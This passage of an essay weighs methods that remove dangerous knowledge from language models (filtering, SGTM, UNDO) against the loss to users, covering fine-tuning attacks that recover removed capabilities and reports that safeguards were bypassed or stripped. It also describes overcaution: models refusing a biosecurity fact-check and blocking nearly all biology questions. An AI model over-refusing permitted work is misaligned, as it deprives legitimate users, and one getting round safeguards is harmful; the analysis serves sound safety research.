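Both kinds of filter make mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still give strong protection if the developer lowers its threshold to remove more text and makes up for the lost data with more pretraining. This shifts some of the burden from users to the developer, as long as the developer has text and computing to spare.

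### Confining a subject to weights that the developer deletes

No filter catches everything, and a capable model may learn a lot from the little that slips through. Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which leaves the dangerous text in the training data and controls which weights learn from it. The developer first reserves a small group of weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. The training program then treats text according to its label:

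| Text | What the program does | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Cancels changes to the general weights | Reserved only |
| Labelled as harmless | Switches the reserved weights off | General only |
| Unlabelled | Trains normally | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This does little harm to other abilities, because the developer trained the model on harmless text with those weights switched off.

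The method differs most from filtering in how it handles unlabelled text. Once the labelled examples have built up knowledge in the reserved weights, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change those weights most. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each group of weights responded to each kind of text.

They tested the effect of bad labels on a model with 64 million weights, which they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The aim was to remove Spanish, and they hid some of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled text. They measured how much got through as

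leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model equally well ÷ Spanish tokens that the labels missed

When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this test was still tiny. SGTM also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

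In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. For any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. The SGTM model would have needed 5% to 6% more computing to match the unfiltered model's general performance. The filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on general subjects, because all their training was on other material.

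The results were different for neighbouring subjects. Even the weak filter left the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the unfiltered model, though it had removed no articles from those categories. SGTM reduced performance in these subjects more than the weak filter did, but less than the strict one.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

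| Defence | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

If we treat the weakly filtered model as one that never learned the subject, the relative effort of recovery is 13 ÷ 85, or about 0.15, for RMU and 92 ÷ 85, or about 1.08, for SGTM. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may be partly due to SGTM's weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general performance, the two recovered similarly in the later part of the attack.

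The two filters also come close to providing the missing test of the third premise, which would compare a model that lacks only the target with one that also lacks the surrounding science. The strict filter removed three more subjects and raised the number of tokens the attacker needed from 85 to 92 million, or about 8%. Some of that increase probably came from removing biology in the medical and chemical articles, which the weak filter had let through. The wider loss therefore made recovery only slightly harder, at least by this measure. However, the models were small, and the attack had to restore only biology. An attacker who also needed the chemistry would have had to use additional tokens to restore it.

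### Damaging the weights and then repairing them

A developer has to plan for filtering or SGTM before pretraining begins. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for a model that already exists. The method grew out of an experiment with two small models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. They then gave the same imitation training to a new model with random weights, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's old weights had made Korean easy to recover even after its outputs changed.

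One could therefore unlearn a subject and then train a completely new model to imitate the result, but this costs about as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method. The result no longer shows the unwanted ability and acts as the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
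3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher's outputs on ordinary text, until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping.

The damage follows a simple formula:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a random number multiplied by 0.06. The value of α can range from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the old weights entirely.

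Chen and colleagues found that repairing a damaged model can also bring back what it forgot. UNDO avoids this by damaging all the weights, including those that unlearning leaves unchanged, and by training the copy with a teacher that no longer displays the unwanted ability.

To measure the exchange of computing for resistance, Lee and colleagues attacked each model with 500 steps of fine-tuning at several learning rates and kept the attacker's best result. They calculated

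share of the gap closed = (UNDO − unlearning alone) ÷ (perfect filtering − unlearning alone)

where each term is the model's performance on the unwanted task after the attack. Suppose the attack restores 80% accuracy after unlearning alone, 20% after perfect filtering and 35% after UNDO. UNDO has then closed (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80), or 75%, of the gap.

For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computing used for repair, and even an α of 0.2 increased it noticeably. Lee and colleagues also tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction, which required an α of about 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

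The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion weights, and the WMDP questions. Lee and colleagues used a milder α of 0.25 and shrank the weights without adding random numbers. The treated models relearned the material more slowly than models given unlearning alone. But their MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other defences balanced resistance and usefulness about as well. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, since they retrained on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. More computing might remove the loss, but in this test, their most realistic, the UNDO models were still damaged at release.

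### Who pays, and when the choice becomes final

| Approach | When the developer has to plan it | Main cost to the developer | Loss to users in the tests | How to change the choice later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Before pretraining | Lost text, and under 1% extra computing | Neighbouring subjects | Add the missing text by fine-tuning, or retrain |
| Token filtering | Before pretraining | Labels for every token | Slight loss in biology | The same |
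| SGTM | Before pretraining | 5% to 6% extra computing | Neighbouring subjects | Use the version from before deletion |
| UNDO | Any time after training | Up to 60–80% of the computing for retraining | 4.88% on MMLU | Start again from the original model |

The differences in computing matter most for large models. If pretraining costs $200 million, a 5% penalty comes to $10 million, and UNDO at its strongest would cost at least $120 million. Few developers would pay that for a safeguard alone. But many already train small models to imitate large ones, because small models are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that these developers could first make the large model unlearn the dangerous subject, at little extra cost.

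UNDO has the advantage when a developer discovers only after pretraining that a model has learned too much about some subject. Filtering that subject out would then require pretraining again, and SGTM can delete only what the developer had chosen to confine. UNDO needs just the finished model, a small forget set and plenty of ordinary text.

If the developer removes too much data, fine-tuning can teach the filtered model the missing material. Filtering doesn't interfere with ordinary training, so the hospital in Iceland could still adapt the model to its notes, and a vaccine researcher could teach it the missing virology. The researcher would have to do the same training as an attacker, but would probably have the right papers and know which ones mattered. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that material added after pretraining may not work as well as material included from the start.

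SGTM avoids that problem because one training run yields two models, one from before the deletion and one from after. The developer could publish the second and let vetted researchers use the first through its own servers. It would still have to guard the first, because anyone who stole it would get the deleted capabilities too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a company could give only trusted users access to a database of the withheld papers.

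All of these choices end for an open-weight model on the day of release.

The methods also share a limit that extra computing cannot remove. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as producing abuse, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Earlier researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. None of these methods can deny attackers a skill such as finding software flaws without also denying it to other users.

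## When the harm prevented outweighs the loss

Removing a skill takes it from every user, so the removal has to prevent enough harm to justify that loss and any other damage it causes. Testing this fourth premise of the case for accepting damage requires measuring the harm prevented and the value lost on the same scale.

### A rule for accepting damage

Let d stand for an amount of damage. The developer should accept it only if

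s × r(d) × H > U(d)

- H is the expected harm from misuse, meaning the harm that people would do with the help of AI models and couldn't have done without it, weighted by how likely it is.
- s is the share of misusers who depend on this particular model, because nothing else available would serve them as well.
- r(d) is the share of those people whom the defence stops when it does damage d.
- U(d) is the value that legitimate users lose, in the same units as H.

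Take some invented figures. Expected harm is 1,000, the loss to users is 50, and the defence stops 30% of the misusers who depend on the model. If only a tenth of misusers depend on it, the harm prevented is

0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30

The damage costs 50 and prevents 30, so the developer should reject it. If half of all misusers depend on the model, the result is

0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 150

and the developer should accept the damage. The defence is equally strong in both cases. The answer changes because attackers have fewer alternatives in the second.

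Damage can pass this test and still be mostly wasted. Suppose that half of misusers depend on the model and the developer can choose between a mild defence that costs users 5 and a severe one that costs them 50. If both stop 30%, both prevent 150 and both pass, but the severe one throws away 45 for nothing. And if the same safeguards would stop 30% without doing any damage at all, the mild defence wastes its 5 as well. A developer should therefore test each increase in damage, from d₁ to d₂, separately:

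s × [r(d₂) − r(d₁)] × H > U(d₂) − U(d₁)

When r(d) is flat, the left side is zero, and the damage brings no benefit however large H is. RMU came close to this in the comparison with and without the CIR filter, where the more damaged model was slightly less resistant to recovery.

The rule also treats all misusers as equally dangerous. But the people who most need a particular model are probably the least skilled, so a defence could stop many of them without preventing most of the harm.

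### Undamaged rivals

The share of misusers who depend on a particular model falls quickly once similar models are available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how similar open models can be. It compares Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection, with twelve other open models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored 61%, and four Chinese models scored between 60% and 60.7%. The lowest of the thirteen scored 48.3%, well above the 31% reference score for human experts.

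If only Reflection had damaged Beam's knowledge of pathogens, an attacker could have switched to one of the other four and lost at most a percentage point. The attacker might not have needed a recovery attack either. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while ten of the thirteen models refused 35.9% or fewer.

Reflection justifies releasing Beam by comparing it with other models and concluding that it adds no material risk beyond what they already pose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise treats the added risk as minimal when a model only offers what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. A developer who accepts that reasoning should also accept that damaging such a model prevents very little harm.

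The trouble is that every developer can reason this way at once. Imagine five equally capable models, each with a loss to users of 50 if its developer damages it. Damaging one prevents almost nothing because attackers have the other four. If the five developers acted together and 90% of misusers depended on the group, the sum would be

0.9 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 270

against a total loss of 250, and the damage would just be worthwhile. But this works only for abilities that no earlier open model has, since the copies that people have already downloaded stay as they are.

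A single developer can therefore expect a high s only while its model is clearly ahead of others in a dangerous ability, and that lead may be short. Suppose the figures of 150 prevented and 50 lost each cover one year. If an undamaged rival catches up after six months, the damage prevents only 75, while users who keep the damaged model for two years lose 100.

Attackers can probably switch models faster than legitimate users, because an attacker with no product to maintain only has to download another file. A November 2026 report by the chairs of two US House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on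 Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months.

The chairs want American alternatives and regard the Chinese models as a security risk, so their report argues for a policy. Ordinary business use is also weak evidence of how much a model would help someone building a weapon. Their evidence on computer security is more relevant. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

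An American company that removed security skills from its own open model would leave other companies' models untouched, and attackers might not have chosen its model anyway. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that neither Beam nor the open model Meta released a day earlier matched the best Chinese models on a common test of command-line work.

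Open models can also gain harmful abilities from the harmless-looking outputs of stronger models, as Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*.

### What happened when OxyContin became harder to abuse

None of this proves that attackers would switch models. Some might give up when the first one doesn't work. Drug policy researchers have measured what people did after one product became harder to misuse.

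OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid slowly over 12 hours. Crushing or dissolving the original pill released the whole dose at once, which made the pill attractive to misuse and very dangerous. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve and stopped distributing the old one. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole still got pain relief. In the terms used for models, it was meant to fail only on tampering.

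The new version reduced misuse. Alpert, Powell and Pacula report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) that self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths, which had been roughly level since 1999, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same years.

The two trends could have coincided without one causing the other, especially since governments were changing other opioid policies at the time. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared American states. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where more people had misused OxyContin, and they did, beginning the year after the pill changed. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had nearly identical levels and trends in heroin deaths. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse,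 there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

The result held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general didn't. They estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That increase largely offset the drop in deaths from other opioids, so the new pill had no net effect on overdose deaths.

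Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey that supports this. Of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs.

Not everyone accepts that the new pill was the main cause. A 2016 review argued that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths rose slowly from 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain the sharp break in 2010. An analysis that the Cato Institute published also found that heroin deaths replaced opioid deaths one for one. *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) concluded that the change eventually raised the overall overdose rate by moving people into illegal markets. In an article from the American Economic Association, Alpert suggested that the new pill might discourage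 people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would show up only later and that these comparisons could miss.

The new pill cut misuse by about 40%, which gives it a substantial r in the rule for accepting damage, but so many people had an alternative that it prevented no deaths on balance. If Powell and Pacula are right, the rule overstates the benefit of a defence, because it assumes that switching to a substitute leaves the harm unchanged. When the substitute is more dangerous, the benefit can be negative, in which case the defence isn't worth having even if legitimate users lose nothing.

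The comparison with AI models is weakest on motive, because people with an opioid addiction have a pressing physical need that someone idly asking a model about weapons lacks. A larger share of would-be attackers might therefore stop, and a 40% drop in attempts might be worth a lot even if most of the remaining attackers found another model. But overdose deaths come from many separate decisions, while a biological attack could come from one person, so average behaviour is a poor guide to what the rare person who is both determined and capable would do.

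In other ways, switching is easier with models than it was with drugs. Heroin users had to find a dealer, pay and risk arrest, whereas anyone can download a rival model legally and for free. People can also keep copying an undamaged model, while the old OxyContin pills ran out.

### What models add for novices

Even if attackers had no other model to use, damaging a model could prevent only the harm that models make possible. Harm by someone who would have succeeded with textbooks and a search engine doesn't count towards H. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn those answers into laboratory work.

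Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

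Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did get further along the way, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a person with a model is about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That ratio can be turned into a share:

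share of assisted successes due to the model = 1 − 1 ÷ ratio

If using a model multiplied the success rate by 1.42, the model accounts for about 30% of the successes among the people who used it. At 2.62 it accounts for 62%, and at 0.74 people would have done better without it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one.

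Models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or wrote programs for biological problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, so novices might do better still with practice.

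Novices did well at a screen and badly at a bench partly because the models gave them bad advice, so the gap is weaker evidence that manual skill protects us. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to the participants' notebooks and conversations from the laboratory trial. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 21% at the hands-on stage. But many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, which puts the success rate as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

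Other recent work suggests that the 2025 trial understates the present risk. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

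Reflection ran a small trial with two newer models, Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Twenty people without scientific training, ten per model, had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material help to novices. The trial can't establish that, because nobody worked without a model for comparison. Average scores are also a poor measure of the danger, since it may come from a single person.

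Novices may be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university-level biology may gain more from a model because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases of biology research that Anthropic found among Claude users. All five involved scientists. Trained people would raise H, but they are harder to stop, since they can find missing material elsewhere and supply it in a prompt.

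### Small chances of catastrophe

For most dangerous uses of AI, H would be an estimate of fairly ordinary harms, but for biological weapons it depends on an event that might never happen. Suppose misuse of models could cause an attack that kills 10 million people. If the chance each year is one in 10,000, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, as in the first example, and if the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. With s at 0.5 and r at 0.3, damage would prevent 150 expected deaths a year in the first case and 1.5 in the second, but no trial of novices can distinguish between those probabilities.

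People who reason by expected value say that we should multiply anyway, because the deaths would be no less real for having been unlikely. Critics object that the decision then belongs to whoever makes the most frightening guess. A developer can make the disagreement easier to discuss by working out how likely the attack would have to be for the damage to break even:

break-even chance = U(d) ÷ (s × r(d) × deaths in the attack)

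If users' loss is equivalent to 50 deaths a year and half of misusers depend on the model, the harm prevented outweighs the loss when the yearly chance of a catastrophe exceeds one in 30,000. If only one in a hundred misusers depends on the model, the chance must exceed one in 600. Biosecurity experts may still disagree about which figure is plausible, but they would be arguing about a stated number. Even someone who fears a catastrophe needs to know about rival models, because they affect how many misusers depend on this one.

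### Losses that make the danger worse

The value lost, U(d), is almost as hard to estimate. Unlearning experiments measure it as a drop in test scores, and nobody knows how many hours of vaccine research are lost when a model drops ten points on MMLU. The loss also depends on whether users can work around the damage. A virologist who can paste the missing papers into a prompt, or switch to an undamaged model, loses less than one who can't.

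Refusals show some of what happens to defensive work when models won't help. People whose job is to prevent weapons are the most likely to run into safeguards against them. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes asking AI models to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject matter, and Turner finished the checking by hand. Harmless questions usually cause less trouble. Beam, for example, answered 97.2% of the harmless biology prompts in its refusal test.

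A refusal cost Turner some time, but wrong answers from a damaged model could do more harm. If they slow down work on vaccines, treatments or software repairs, the attacks that still happen will do more damage. The harm prevented then has to cover two losses:

s × r(d) × H > U(d) + added harm from weaker defences

In the example where the damage prevents 150 units of expected harm, 850 remain. If weaker defences make the remaining harm 5% worse, they add 42.5 units, and the total loss rises from 50 to 92.5. The damage is still worthwhile, but its net benefit falls from 100 to 57.5. Slower vaccine work would also worsen natural outbreaks, which kill people whether or not anyone misuses a model.

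In computer security, the added harm could easily exceed the benefit. An attacker can use an undamaged rival model to find a flaw in a hospital's software. If the hospital's security team relies on a damaged model, the team may miss it. The team could switch too, but its employer may forbid Chinese models or need months to approve one. When attackers have good alternatives, damaging a model harms defenders the most and stops the fewest attackers.

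### Precaution

Someone who worries about a pandemic may think these calculations are irrelevant, because waiting to measure an irreversible harm means waiting until it has happened. A developer who publishes a weakened open-weight model can also release the full version later if the fear turns out to be exaggerated, but can't withdraw the full version once it is published. On this view, the developer should accept some loss now to keep that choice open.

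Comparing a model with its rivals on release day can't fully answer that concern. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that this comparison doesn't settle how much harm the model may cause later, since users can fine-tune it and better reasoning makes misuse more practical. A model that looks redundant at release may become the one that people build on.

But precaution alone doesn't limit how much a developer can remove. An unmeasured chance of catastrophe could be used to justify removing virology, then all of biology, then the ability to reason about experiments. The losses can also be irreversible, since publishing the full model later doesn't help a patient who died because a treatment arrived a year late. Anyone who counts speculative harms from release also has to count speculative harms from damaging the model. Losing an unlikely but enormous benefit, such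 as a vaccine that stops the next pandemic, can be as bad as the catastrophe the developer wants to prevent.

Precaution is a stronger argument when the uncertainty is about H than when it is about the other terms. If undamaged rivals are equally good, or attackers can recover the capability as quickly from the damaged model as from an undamaged one, then s or the gain in r is close to zero, and a larger H hardly increases the benefit. Developers can check both to some extent before release, by testing rival models and by attacking their own with and without the damage. Those attacks measure how much work recovery takes but not how many people would do it, so they can't give an exact value for r. But if they show that the damage adds no work, the developer has no precautionary reason to impose it.

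## Who should decide how much damage is acceptable

A developer can find out how much protection some damage would add by testing rival models and attacking its own. Those tests can't determine whether a virologist should have to lose a useful tool for that protection. The fifth premise of the case for accepting damage is that someone is entitled to make that choice for everyone. At present, developers mostly make it themselves, under rules that cover risk in some detail but barely address lost usefulness.

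### What current rules require

Companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union have legal duties under its AI Act, and a voluntary code gives them one way to meet those duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the part on safety and security. A company that signs it agrees to do three things:

1. For each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons, choose criteria for what is acceptable and justify them. The criteria are usually levels of capability that the model must not reach without further safeguards.
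2. Compare the model with those criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
3. Go ahead with developing or releasing the model only if the risks are acceptable.

The company therefore both writes and applies the criteria, although the European Commission's AI Office can question its reasons. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand fine-tuning attacks, which favours tamper resistance. But the code doesn't limit how much usefulness a company may give up for it. A company that removed all biology knowledge from a model could meet these commitments as easily as one that removed only weapons knowledge, and perhaps more easily.

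Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do, including in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses the controls independently, and a committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

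The White House published the accord's first deadlines in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

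The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't limit collateral damage. An auditor who checks only whether a control works would approve one that blocks every weapons question by making the model useless at biology. Neither Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, nor any Chinese developer has signed the accord.

Developers publish some figures on how their safeguards affect users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests on some sensitive topics to an older, weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

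As with MMLU averages, a low overall figure can hide a heavy loss for a few people. Suppose one session in 50 is about biology, and the safeguards interrupt all of those sessions and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is

(0.02 × 100%) + (0.98 × 2%) ≈ 4%

which is under 5%, although a biologist can hardly use the model for work. This is close to what happened. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August it rewrote the rules, which cut these interruptions by about 85%, but it kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

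Anthropic has also published test scores with and without the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out a footnote about the next version, Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score on a coding test by 5.1 points, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 lost only 0.7 points on a test of scientific research. But for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the table gives only the less restricted version's score, so readers can't tell how much ordinary users lose where the loss is probably largest.

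None of this damages the model itself, and Anthropic can restore access to the abilities. A company that damages an open-weight model makes the same kind of choice but has less chance to correct it. Like the European code and the accord, these Anthropic documents state no maximum loss the company would accept.

### The developer's claim

The usual argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that it has the most knowledge relevant to making a good one. Before release, the developer has the weights and the test results, so it knows best what the model can do, what each safeguard takes away and how well the protected model resists attack. It can also act quickly, as Anthropic did when it changed the biology rules within two months.

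Knowing the most about a choice doesn't entitle the developer to make it for other people, and the developer also has money at stake. This can lead it to accept too little damage, because customers leave a weak model for a better one. It can also lead the developer to accept too much, because it would face lawsuits and bad publicity if someone used the model in an attack, whereas nobody is likely to sue over a treatment that a damaged model didn't help to find. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers might also profit from an open-weight model that nobody else can fine-tune.

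Another argument is that a company owns its model and, if it gives the model away for free, doesn't owe anyone a complete one. It could have published nothing, so a virologist who gets a model without virology is no worse off than before. This is a good reply to the charge that a company has no right to weaken its own product, but it depends on two conditions. Users have to know what is missing, because a researcher who unknowingly relies on a damaged model can be worse off than one who has no model. They also have to be free to choose another model. If a government required every developer to remove the same knowledge, the virologist would have no alternative, and a company's right to publish what it likes would not justify the loss.

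Owning a model doesn't justify publishing it undamaged. An attacker might use it to kill people who never downloaded the model and can't decline the risk. A developer therefore needs a better justification for exposing strangers to serious danger than for giving its own users a weaker product.

### Government and its secrets

There is a strong case for governments to decide, because a model can affect people who never deal with its developer. Someone answerable to the public should make choices that impose risks or losses on strangers, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Governments also have intelligence about who is trying to acquire weapons, which helps in estimating how much harm a defence might prevent.

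A government can move fast when it wants to, though critics say governments are too slow. The European code did take nine months to draft, and new models are released every few months. But after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, both were withdrawn under American export controls and made available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a method of getting past the safeguards had prompted the controls, and that a new filter blocked it in over 99% of cases.

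Secrecy is harder to excuse, because a vaccine researcher can't challenge an unannounced decision to remove virology from a model, and voters can't judge a policy they haven't seen. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a government can't publish everything it knows about people seeking weapons. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In September, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, published a coalition letter asking the president to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models.

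A government also answers only to its own citizens. After the export controls, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. If American officials decided which capabilities an open-weight model should lose, doctors at the hospital in Iceland, who can't vote in American elections, would bear part of the loss.

### Experts without a mandate

An independent expert body could avoid some of these problems. Judging damage takes knowledge of both biology and machine learning, which few officials have. Experts who don't work for the developer have less reason to favour its sales, and a standing body could compare many models by the same methods. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European code already requires companies to have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one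 that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Nobody elected these experts, though, and part of the question isn't technical. For the rule for accepting damage, they can estimate how many misusers a defence would stop and how much work legitimate users would lose, but they have no special authority to decide how many delayed treatments are worth one prevented attack. Their training may also bias them, since people who have spent their careers studying biological weapons will easily imagine attacks but may find it harder to picture what a school loses when a model stops answering questions about viruses.

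It would help if experts published their estimates, with the range of disagreement, and a minister or legislature decided how to weigh the losses against the risk. The public would then know whether an unpopular decision came from a forecast or from a judgment about values. Experts would still make value judgments when choosing which losses to measure, but the most contested choice would be left to people the public can replace.

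### The people who use the model

Users and researchers can argue that the damage should require their consent. They bear the loss, they know best how it would affect their work, and people generally shouldn't have to make sacrifices they haven't accepted.

Users' consent can't settle how much damage is acceptable, because an epidemic would also harm people who never agreed to the model's release. Users can accept a loss for themselves, but not a risk of death for everyone else. Users also include attackers, who would oppose the damage.

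Even among legitimate users, a vote would give odd results. If a million people use a model and 500 of them are virologists, almost everyone could vote to remove virology without losing anything, and the virologists, who have the most at stake, would be outvoted. Users therefore have a strong claim to be heard, particularly those who would lose most, but a weak claim to decide.

Downstream deployers, the companies and institutions that build services on a model, have a more limited claim. They can accept damage to their own products without deciding for anyone else. They know what they need the model for and are often responsible for what it does. A bank's customer service assistant doesn't need virology, so the bank can remove that knowledge with almost no loss of usefulness, in the spirit of Casper's 2023 proposal to limit models to what their intended uses require.

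For the same reason, deployers can't decide how much damage an open-weight model should have when it is published. An attacker can download the original no matter what the bank removes from its copy. Deployers are also hard to hold accountable for a harm because, as Casper and colleagues note, open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries.

### Different access for different users

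A developer that does not release its weights can make different decisions for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which costs the same.

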